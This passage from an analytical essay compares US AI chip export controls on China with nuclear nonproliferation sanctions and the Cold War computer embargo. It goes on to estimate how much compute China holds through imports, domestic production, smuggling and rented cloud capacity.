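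Records from inside these governments would be the best way to decide between the explanations. Miller mostly infers whether a government believed a threat from whether it complied. Macdonald points out that this is risky because a government may believe a threat and still defy it for domestic reasons. Miller concedes the point. He found few declassified documents, could not read some of the languages, and relied on other historians where he could. If the motives of governments in the 1970s are still this hard to document, an analyst is unlikely to find much evidence of why a company in Shenzhen canceled a cluster in 2023.

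### Exceptions and broken promises

The United States has not punished every country that defied it. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who also reviewed Miller's book, lists several exceptions. Carter used waivers to keep shipping fuel to India after the 1978 act. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program and gave the country military aid. The United States also kept quiet about a suspected South African nuclear test that year. Sarkar concludes that the laws satisfied critics in Congress but "in reality did little".

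That goes too far. Miller replies that the United States did derail the South Korean and Taiwanese programs in this period, and that it persuaded France and West Germany to be more careful about what they exported. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) adds that even with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, the United States tried to prevent a bomb before settling for limits on testing and further development. A waiver also does less damage to deterrence if nobody could have predicted it. Pakistan started its program years before the invasion of Afghanistan, so it couldn't have counted on that war to protect it. But once the United States has made such exceptions, other governments can hope to become useful enough to earn one.

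More recent work has focused on whether the United States can keep its promises to lift sanctions. Miller (2019) recommends prompt, meaningful relief for countries that give up their programs, including government export credits, clearer rules on what business is legal, and sometimes an end to sanctions imposed for other reasons. If most of the sanctions will stay in place whatever a country does, they no longer give it a reason to stop. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduced the roundtable, similarly argues that the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party.

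Rewards have to be conditional too. Coe argues that American offers failed to stop France and Pakistan because both expected to get the rewards even if they continued their programs. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) studied attempts to stop running programs between 1945 and 2012, and found that lasting cooperation worked best while coercion risked backfiring. This is consistent with Miller's figures, which show that sanctions usually fail once a program is running, and it suggests that punishment is the wrong way to stop many programs that deterrence failed to prevent.

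The conditions that made the threats effective may also be fading. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American power, leverage and domestic agreement on nonproliferation are all eroding. A government that expects the United States to need it more in ten years, or to care less about the spread of nuclear weapons, has less reason to fear sanctions if it starts a program.

### Which AI developers face a comparable threat

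Miller's findings apply to AI when an actor can avoid a penalty by not pursuing frontier development, would lose a lot if penalized, and expects the United States to impose the penalty. Few potential frontier developers meet all three conditions.

| Actor | Penalty it could avoid by holding back | Dependence on the United States | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Almost none | Extensive trade, but it can retaliate | Insulated target |
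| Existing Chinese lab | Almost none, since most controls apply whatever it trains | High for chips, though it has some alternatives | Insulated target with a program under way |
| Ally or Gulf state with an AI program | None for training a frontier model, but it may lose chips if it lets others divert them | High for chips, and often for defense | South Korea, but without a threat against the program itself |
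| Data center owner with Chinese customers | Loss of future American chips | High if it can't expand without them | Dependent ally after 1976 |

China trades heavily with the United States, so it is more exposed to American penalties than North Korea is, but it can retaliate, as the arrangement over minerals and the Affiliates Rule showed. The United States also has no aid to China or troops there that it could threaten to withdraw. Chinese companies were already training large models when the controls began in October 2022, and if the nuclear record is any guide, we should expect few of them to stop because of American penalties. We cannot use that record to judge how much the controls slowed these companies by denying them chips.

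Dependence on the United States deterred American allies from building a bomb because they could keep their aid and reactor fuel by not building one. Chinese labs depend on American chips, but the United States does not offer them chips in exchange for not developing frontier AI.

Even where the threat is conditional, nuclear sanctions had a firmer basis. Congress passed the nuclear laws, which have remained in force for decades, whereas Commerce wrote the chip rules, and the government has already reversed course on them more than once. A data center owner in Malaysia could reasonably expect another reversal, or an exemption if its government became important enough to the United States. But if Commerce does cut off a large owner under the November rule, others will have an example to learn from. Miller's design suggests checking whether they do by comparing owners that need American chips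 to expand with owners that don't. If the threat deters owners, the first group should turn away more Chinese customers after the rule than the second.

A frontier model can earn money, whereas a nuclear weapon may bring security and prestige but no income. A threat large enough to stop a weapons program might therefore not stop an AI program. Threats to cut off technology can also make the target more eager to have its own, much as the prospect of losing American troops made some allies want a bomb.

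Countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia most resemble the governments Miller thinks the United States deterred, since they rely on it for both chips and security. But the United States hasn't told them not to train frontier models, so if they don't, that isn't evidence that a threat worked. If it started selling them chips only if they kept their training runs below some limit, Miller's findings would give it some reason to expect them to comply, as long as it could verify their compliance and they couldn't get comparable chips elsewhere.

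## What supply controls on nuclear and Cold War technology show about delay

Most chip controls withhold something a developer needs instead of threatening a penalty, so their closest precedents are controls on the supply of nuclear and computing technology. Such controls can make a determined government's work harder and more expensive but can't completely block it, and their supporters mostly claim that they delay it. Many nuclear programs took decades, and computers built in the Soviet bloc trailed Western ones by years. But progress might have been slow in both cases even with open supply, so an analyst has to work out how much of the delay the controls caused.

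### Why later nuclear projects took longer

Nuclear weapons projects launched after 1970 went much more slowly than earlier ones. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) counts 17 projects that a country's top leaders had clearly committed to, and measures each from its launch to the first nuclear test or, for Israel and Pakistan, to the first weapons reportedly ready without a test. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years. If the launch date made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all seven early projects were among the ten successes.

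The 17-year average understates the slowdown because it leaves out the projects that never finished. If each of those seven projects ran for ten years, for example, the ten later projects would have taken 121 years in total to produce three bombs. That is about 40 years per bomb, compared with seven years per bomb before 1970. A study of delay should count the years spent on unsuccessful projects, because omitting them is the same mistake as omitting threats from a study of sanctions.

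Hymans blames management for the slowdown more than export bans and inspections, which were feeble until the early 1990s, although the slowdown began in the 1970s. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, because the countries that succeeded had an average income per person of $3,773 when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. The early projects mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work, whereas later ones were mostly in developing countries whose leaders interfered in technical decisions. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium, the material for a bomb.

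Libya is his best evidence, because it got around the controls and still failed. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani weapons scientist, who also supplied blueprints for a bomb. When Libya gave up its program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Good management helped China test a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. The general in charge let the experts make the technical decisions. The turmoil of Mao's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, badly disrupted China's unfinished nuclear submarine project.

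But the controls on supply may have been strong even though inspections were weak. Miller notes that in the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking proposed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in attaching stricter safeguards to them. Eliza Gheorghe's research, reviewed by the scholarly forum ISSF, suggests that governments found foreign support for weapons programs more easily early in the Cold War than later. Supply therefore tightened at about the time projects slowed. Hymans also says that Iraq came to depend on unreliable and exploitative suppliers, which could be an effect of controls if more reputable firms refused to sell.

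Deterrence could also have made the later projects slower on average. If the threat of sanctions persuaded well-run American allies not to start, as Miller argues, a larger share of the remaining projects would have been in badly run countries. Deterrence would then help explain why so many projects had the poor management that slowed them. For AI, chip shortages could instead bias the average toward faster projects if they leave only the most capable companies developing frontier models.

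Even for a single well-studied project, it's hard to say when it would have finished without interference. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks that estimate overrated Iraq's program. He also objects to imagining ten more years of undisturbed work, because Saddam Hussein would have had to stay out of Kuwait and keep his faith in the scientists. He argues that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. For chip controls, that means imagining a world without the chip rules but with the same restrictions on chipmaking tools and the same rivalry between the two governments.

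### Programs that slow down on purpose

A program may also take a long time because the government isn't hurrying. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, distinguishes a program's stage, or how far it has got, from its pace, which leaders can decide to speed up or slow down. Leaders usually make these decisions in secret, and the results appear months or years later.

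Pakistan started its nuclear weapons program in 1972 and decided to speed it up in 1975 and again in 1977, but didn't produce highly enriched uranium until 1983. Its leaders slowed the program in 1989 because they thought Pakistan could already deter an attack, and possibly also to reassure the United States. The program therefore took 11 years to produce bomb material and 26 years to reach its first bomb test, in 1998. Export controls may explain some of the first 11 years, but measuring delay by the test date would also count the nine years after the deliberate slowdown.

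To explain these decisions, Koch uses event-history models, which estimate the chance that something will happen in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. She finds that governments with more independent nuclear agencies are more likely to speed up, and that those with weaker civilian control over the military are less likely to. An analyst would have to account for both of these domestic factors before attributing a delay to export controls.

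The same kind of model could estimate delay from controls. If a program has a 10% chance of finishing a stage each year, the stage will take ten years on average, and if controls cut that chance to 5%, it will take 20. However, it is hard to find programs that faced different controls but were otherwise alike. In later work, Koch divides the nuclear age into three periods, beginning in 1941, 1965 and 1975, each with heavier international constraints than the last. Comparing programs across those periods would measure the combined effect of treaties, sanctions, export controls and changing attitudes, so it couldn't isolate the effect of supply controls.

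Governments can also acquire the technology to make bomb material and then wait to build a bomb. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that only a handful of countries have acquired this technology, and that over the previous five decades they had tended to delay or forgo building weapons with it. A Chinese lab might likewise choose to wait, and the dates of its models can't distinguish that choice from a shortage of chips, though the dates of its decisions might.

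### Centrifuges that countries can build themselves

Export controls shouldn't delay a country much if it can easily make the controlled technology itself. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes this argument about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium used in bombs from the heavier kind. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any materials that export controls could cover. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American and British studies.

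The blogger Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. MIT News reports Kemp's finding that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

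That finding concerns whether countries could build centrifuges, and controls might still affect how soon. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study by Union Carbide, a company working for the US Atomic Energy Commission. It found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. Union Carbide's own centrifuge team of no more than 15 people made rapid progress in 15 months, but it could draw on a Soviet design and American industry. A poorer country starting from nothing would probably have taken longer.

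The delay from blocking a sale also depends on how useful the item would have been, so blocked sales should not all count as equal successes. In the 1950s Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm, but the American occupation authorities blocked the sale. According to the National Security Archive, the machines had so little capacity that they would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Blocking the sale may therefore have delayed Brazil very little, at least in getting a bomb.

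Kemp's claim that the technology is easy and Hymans's claim that most recent projects failed can both be true. A badly run project may fail even with a complete kit, as Libya's did, and a very capable country may not need to import anything. Controls should cause the most delay for countries between these extremes, which could make good use of foreign equipment but can't yet produce their own. Chinese AI labs are in roughly that position. Their engineers can train strong models on American chips, but Chinese factories can't yet make equally good chips in comparable numbers. The controls may therefore delay them more than Kemp's work on centrifuges would suggest.

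### What happens when suppliers help

If withholding technology slows programs down, supplying it should speed them up. Several studies have linked nuclear assistance to weapons. According to Miller's summary, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, and Matthew Kroenig found the same for "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with Kroenig, went further, saying that countries pursuing nuclear weapons rarely develop programs on their own. That is hard to reconcile with Kemp's view that they could.

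These studies compare countries that suppliers chose to help with countries they didn't. A government that wants a bomb will look harder for assistance, and one that already has good engineers is a more attractive customer. Either tendency could make assistance seem more effective than it is. The studies also mostly measure whether a country sought or got a weapon, not how many years the assistance saved.

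Miller's 2017 study covers a narrower kind of help, civilian nuclear power, and found that it had no significant effect on whether countries started weapons programs. From 1954 to 2000, the chance of starting a weapons program in any year was 0.25% for countries without a working power reactor and 0.17% for countries with one. Counting reactors under construction reverses the comparison, with 0.51% for countries that had a reactor working or under construction and 0.20% for the rest. But these percentages are based on only about 15 program starts. When Miller accounted for each country's wealth and industry, a nuclear power program raised the odds of starting a weapons program by about 40%, which was far from statistically significant, while having an industrial base raised the odds sevenfold.

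He also checked whether nuclear power programs helped countries get nuclear weapons. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had a power program got them (44%), compared with three of the eight that had no power program (37.5%). If North Korea is counted as having had a power program, the figures become 50% and about 29%. Reclassifying this one debatable case turns almost no effect into a large one, so the data can't rule out a substantial benefit.

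Nuclear power is also an imperfect test of open supply because it came with conditions. Sweden began its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them to make weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors using American enriched uranium were more economical. The United States kept that fuel cheap to encourage such choices, and supplied it on the condition of inspections. Buying American technology thus made Sweden's civilian program more practical while making it less practical to build a bomb. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) similarly argues that offers of nuclear technology persuaded countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them more to lose if they sought weapons later.

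People who want to sell Nvidia chips to China make a similar argument about dependence. But buyers of American reactor fuel had to accept inspections meant to keep the fuel out of weapons, while approved buyers of H200s can train models as large as they like. The Swedish case supports selling technology on terms that restrain its use, but it offers little evidence about sales without such terms.

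### The embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered arms, nuclear materials and goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers. Members acted by informal consensus, and critics complained that enforcement was weak and inconsistent. The committee lasted until 1994. For most of that time, Soviet-bloc countries could not import Western computers on a large scale, so they copied them.

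The dates of the copies give a rough measure of the lag. The American company Digital Equipment launched the VAX-11/780, an influential 32-bit minicomputer, in 1977. CoCom rules forbade its export to the Soviet bloc, and the East German manufacturer Robotron began producing a copy, the K 1840, in 1988, about 11 years later. Robotron began producing its copy of a smaller machine, the 1985 MicroVAX II, in 1990, about five years after the original.

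Most of the difference between the two delays came before the engineers started work. Robotron began developing the K 1840 in August 1985, almost eight years after the VAX came out, and took about three years. It began the second copy in 1986, only about a year after the original appeared, and took about four. The embargo applied the whole time, so it can't by itself explain why Robotron started so much sooner the second time. East German planners may have had other priorities, or what Robotron learned from the first copy may have let it start the second sooner.

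The lag also depends on whose delay we measure. Without the embargo, an East German factory with enough Western currency could have bought a VAX in the late 1970s, so the embargo may have delayed users by as much as ten years. It may have had the opposite effect on East German computer makers, because Robotron might never have built a 32-bit computer if its customers could have bought a VAX.

Copying also caused delays. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners chose IBM's System/360, a design announced in 1964, as the model for a unified series of mainframes. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop a Soviet design instead. The bloc built more than 15,000 of the mainframes, but a copy can appear only after the original, so the decision made some lag inevitable. Soviet engineers also converted the inch to 25 millimeters instead of 25.4, which put the pins on their chips 2.5 millimeters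 apart instead of 2.54. Over a row of 20 pins, the difference adds up to about three-quarters of a millimeter. This mismatch, which no Western government had imposed, made Soviet chips unsellable outside the bloc and testing equipment more expensive.

It may be impossible to divide the lag neatly among the embargo, central planning and copying, because each made the others worse. The embargo encouraged copying, for example, and central planning made it harder to correct a bad choice of what to copy. In an invented example with only two causes, suppose a well-run industry under embargo would have been two years behind, a centrally planned industry without an embargo four years behind, and an industry with both problems ten years behind. Lifting the embargo would have shortened the lag by six years and fixing the planning would have shortened it by eight, which adds up to 14 years even though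 the whole lag was ten. One historian could therefore blame the embargo for 60% of the lag and another could blame planning for 80%, both with correct arithmetic.

The embargo delayed the Soviet bloc's industry, as it was actually run, by six years, which is the relevant figure for judging the embargo's effect. It would have delayed a well-run industry by only two years. The Soviet case may therefore overstate how much similar controls would delay China, whose technology companies compete with one another and sell around the world.

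Breaches of the controls are another kind of evidence. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) reports that after the Soviet Union obtained nine machines for about $17 million, its submarines became 20 times quieter, and the distance at which American crews could detect them fell from 100 miles to about five. The US Department of Defense estimated that it would cost $30 billion to compensate. If the machines caused the change, withholding them had been a serious obstacle. But Soviet engineers might have made some of the improvement without the machines, so the full change is the most the machines could have contributed.

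### A bomb needs one plant, but frontier AI always needs more chips

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs a certain amount of bomb material, and once it has enough, controls on enrichment can no longer stop it. A frontier AI company has no such threshold, because the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing.

| | Centrifuge plant | Soviet-bloc computers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
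| Amount needed | One small plant, perhaps $20 million in 2014 | Thousands of machines, with newer designs every few years | Tens of thousands of chips or more, and a growing number each year |
| What a single breach can provide | A complete plant, as in Libya | A machine to copy | Computing power in proportion to the number of chips |
| How easy it is to hide | Fits in a cafeteria and needs one diesel generator | Depends on the number of machines | Needs 130 to 180 megawatts for 100,000 chips, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures |
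| End point | Enough uranium for a bomb | None, because Western computers kept improving | None, because the best models keep improving |

For a fixed requirement, the delay is limited. If a government needs 1,000 centrifuges and can buy 500 a year, it will have them in two years. If controls cut its purchases to 250 a year, it will take four. The controls delay the government by two years and cause no further delay once it has all 1,000.

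For a growing requirement, the delay can last indefinitely. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, and a lab always has 1/r as much as the leader. The lab reaches the leader's current level after

ln r / ln g years.

If we use the 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of frontier training runs as a rough stand-in for g, a lab with a fifth of the leader's computing power is about 15 months behind. It stays 15 months behind as long as both labs' computing power grows at that rate. If its computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, it falls about three months further behind every year. The lag in what the models can do may be shorter or longer than this lag in computing power.

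Denying chips may therefore work for longer than denying centrifuges. Smugglers would have to keep delivering more chips every year, and each shipment would add only the computing power of the chips in it. But like the nine machines the Soviet Union obtained, a chipmaking tool can keep producing for years, so one breach of the tool controls could matter more than many smuggled chips.

But a continuing need also gives the target country a lasting reason to develop its own supply. A country that has built its centrifuge plant has little use for a large centrifuge industry, whereas AI developers will keep buying chips, so controls on foreign chips give Chinese manufacturers a steady market in which to improve. The controls can keep developers short of chips only while demand grows faster than the supply of substitutes.

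Reaching a given level of AI capability is closer to the centrifuge case, because it becomes cheaper as chips and training methods improve. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, from the American research organization RAND, models actors that weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth acquiring. Export controls raise the cost and so delay acquisition for a limited time, which governments can extend if they can keep enforcement affordable.

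The date of "success" therefore depends on whether the target is a fixed level of capability or the moving frontier. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model in June 2026 that equals the world's best model of June 2025. Critics can say that the controls failed to keep China from reaching that level, and supporters can say that China is a year behind. That year is not a measure of the delay the controls caused, because the lab might have been six months behind even with all the chips it wanted, in which case the controls added only six months. An analyst should decide in advance which target to use.

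## Estimating how much computing power the controls withheld

The chip controls can slow Chinese AI development only if they leave Chinese developers with less or worse compute than they would have had under open trade. Their actual compute is hard to count because much of it comes from smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Reasonable estimates of what they would have had without the controls vary so widely that they create more uncertainty than any of the counting problems.

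### The calculation

China's actual supply of compute consists of chips it imported legally, chips it made, diverted chips, and capacity its companies rent in other countries. The analyst adds these up, then estimates what China would have bought and made if the United States had restricted chipmaking tools but never chips. Subtracting the actual supply from this estimate gives the amount of compute the controls withheld, and dividing that amount by the estimate gives the share withheld.

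Suppose, as a made-up example, that China imported 2 units of computing power legally, made 4, smuggled in 2 and rented 2, for a total of 10. Under open trade it would have had 32. It would have imported 30 and made only 2, since fewer customers would have wanted Chinese chips, and nobody would have needed to smuggle or rent. The controls therefore withheld 22 units, or 69% of what China would have had. They blocked 28 units of legal imports, but smuggling, renting and extra domestic production replaced 6 of those.

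Now suppose that Beijing would have capped imports at 10 units to protect its own chipmakers, which would still have made 4. The open-trade total falls to 14, and the controls withheld only 4 units, or 29%, even though the number of chips actually in China is the same. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 in 2026 makes such a cap a real possibility. The guess about domestic production hardly matters here. If China would have made 4 units instead of 2 in the first case, the share withheld rises only from 69% to 71%.

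### What China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, gives figures for the four parts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chip companies' financial filings |
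| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Reported shipments and rated speeds |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments and press reports, extended by simulation |
| Rented capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects abroad, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached nearly the same total by starting from the compute that China's models would need for training and use. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

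Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can mislead. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The H20 also has fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic for much of the work of answering users, and according to ChinaTalk it may outperform the H100 at this work. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 460,000. The controls therefore left China much shorter of compute for training models than for running them, at least while H20 sales continued. For Huawei's chips, the conversion may overstate compute, because ChinaTalk uses their advertised speed and outsiders don't know how much of it customers get in practice.

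### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of how much computing power was smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and press reports about chips that had gone missing or been sent toward China. The chips in these reports total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The paper lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each sold, which gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

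Most of that range comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists notice about a quarter of diversion. If all the chips in the allegations had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. There is no good way to choose between these rates. Two cases, those of Megaspeed and of employees of the server maker Supermicro, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. The evidence in Megaspeed's case is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the rest went to China.

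Other estimates aren't fully independent, so they provide less confirmation than they appear to. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure as a starting point for its own estimate, and Epoch AI modeled its count of the gray market on the same work. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named explicitly in six months of government records, and says its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

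*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. The power ratings for Nvidia's eight-chip servers in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) allow a rough conversion to chip counts. At those ratings, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s, or about 840,000 of the newer B200s, which would have the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s. Both counts would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

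The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Nanos and colleagues themselves give an innocent explanation for much of this gap. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product, so when a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which Taiwanese companies may sell to China without restriction. The ratio is therefore of very little use for estimating how many AI chips were smuggled.

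The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs and about right for one full of advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth $11 billion or more in 2026, which would buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each held eight B200s, they would add roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's 660,000, for a total of nearly 1.2 million. The SemiAnalysis figure and Epoch AI's median are therefore closer than they look, because one runs a year later than the other. But the higher conversions of 1.5 gigawatts to H100-equivalents would still require a lot of smuggling that doesn't appear in the public trade data.

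Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of research summaries, reports a similar mismatch for Malaysia alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls this "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling. That caution is appropriate, since Malaysian-made servers sold through Singapore could produce the same gap. Surges in shipments to Malaysia are weaker evidence still. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. But the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May, so honest buyers also had good reason to stock up beforehand.

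### Rented capacity

Renting is probably the largest source of Chinese compute, and it is the least understood. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to estimate upper and lower bounds. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents on the market from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, chips belonging to companies that don't rent them out, and capacity that American frontier labs use. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. Counting only the deals that journalists had reported gave 670,000. King thinks the real figure is close to the lower bound, but the upper bound is about 13 times as high, so the amount remains very uncertain.

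Cloud companies could narrow this uncertainty by disclosing what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, but when ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, none would say. The US government may not have known much more. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that as late as August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented the chips they could not buy.

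During training, chips exchange data mainly with other chips in the same data center, so a company in Beijing can do a large training run entirely on rented chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips this way, because of communication delays over long distances, but that seems too pessimistic. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle than the delays.

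Before the November 2026 rule, rented capacity was set to grow fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, put it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The later figure equals ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute from all sources, which suggests how much computing power depends on whether the rule is enforced.

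### The effect on China's chip industry

The controls may have helped China in one part of this calculation, domestic production. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that their principal effect has been to speed up Chinese self-reliance. An Asia Society commentary counters that China has wanted self-sufficiency since 2014, so the controls can't have created the ambition.

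They agree about the history. In 2014 and 2015, China's government began its largest program to build up its chip industry, which has since received an estimated $150 billion of public money. The program aimed for Chinese manufacturers to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30%. CSIS attributes the shortfall partly to Chinese companies, which could buy better chips abroad and mostly did, despite government urging. Once Washington could cut off that supply at any time, these companies had a reason to buy worse chips from domestic suppliers as insurance.

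The money, the targets and the long expansion in older types of chip therefore can't be effects of the 2022 controls. The controls could have added demand, above all from AI developers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This is plausible, but CSIS supports it mainly with timing, and much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide. Chinese AI chipmakers would probably have grown quickly under open trade too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) is more careful and says only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese production.

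Government orders are the hardest evidence to classify. In 2024 Beijing reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The resulting sales of Chinese chips are an effect of the American controls only if the controls prompted the order, and Beijing might have given it anyway as part of a policy that is now 12 years old.

Market share is also a poor measure of how much the industry has gained. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. In the invented example, the domestic share rises from 2 units in 32, or 6%, under open trade to 4 in 10, or 40%, with the controls. Domestic output only doubles, and most of the rise in share comes from imports falling from 30 units to 6.

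China's domestic chip output adds to its compute, but so far that output is small by American standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. According to the Asia Society, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. IFP argues that Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, so American sales would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese chips. That seems right for 2026, and it also limits how much the controls can have raised Chinese output, because factories already at capacity can't make more chips for extra customers.

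But full factories with guaranteed customers attract investment, and engineers learn from each generation they produce. IFP itself cites a forecast that SMIC will make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. IFP doubts that allowing Nvidia's sales would have made Beijing cut back on such efforts. IFP is probably right about the government, but its critics are concerned with private customers, whose software engineers might have kept using Nvidia's chips if those customers could have bought them. The stimulus from the controls may therefore have been minor by 2026 but could still become important by 2030.

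### Why published gaps range from 2 to 49

Analysts often describe the result of the controls as a compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Published ratios differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries' total AI compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares their best chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), measures the power capacity of all data centers, including those not used for AI.

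| What the ratio compares | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Best American chip and best Huawei chip | 5 times, rising to 17 by 2027 | CFR |
| Compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 6 times, or 12 with strict enforcement | Rhodium Group |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 7 times | Epoch AI |
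| Total AI compute | 9 times | Parrack |
| The world's largest AI data center and Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 14 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute each country is projected to own in 2026 | More than 20 times | King |
| AI compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times | IFP |

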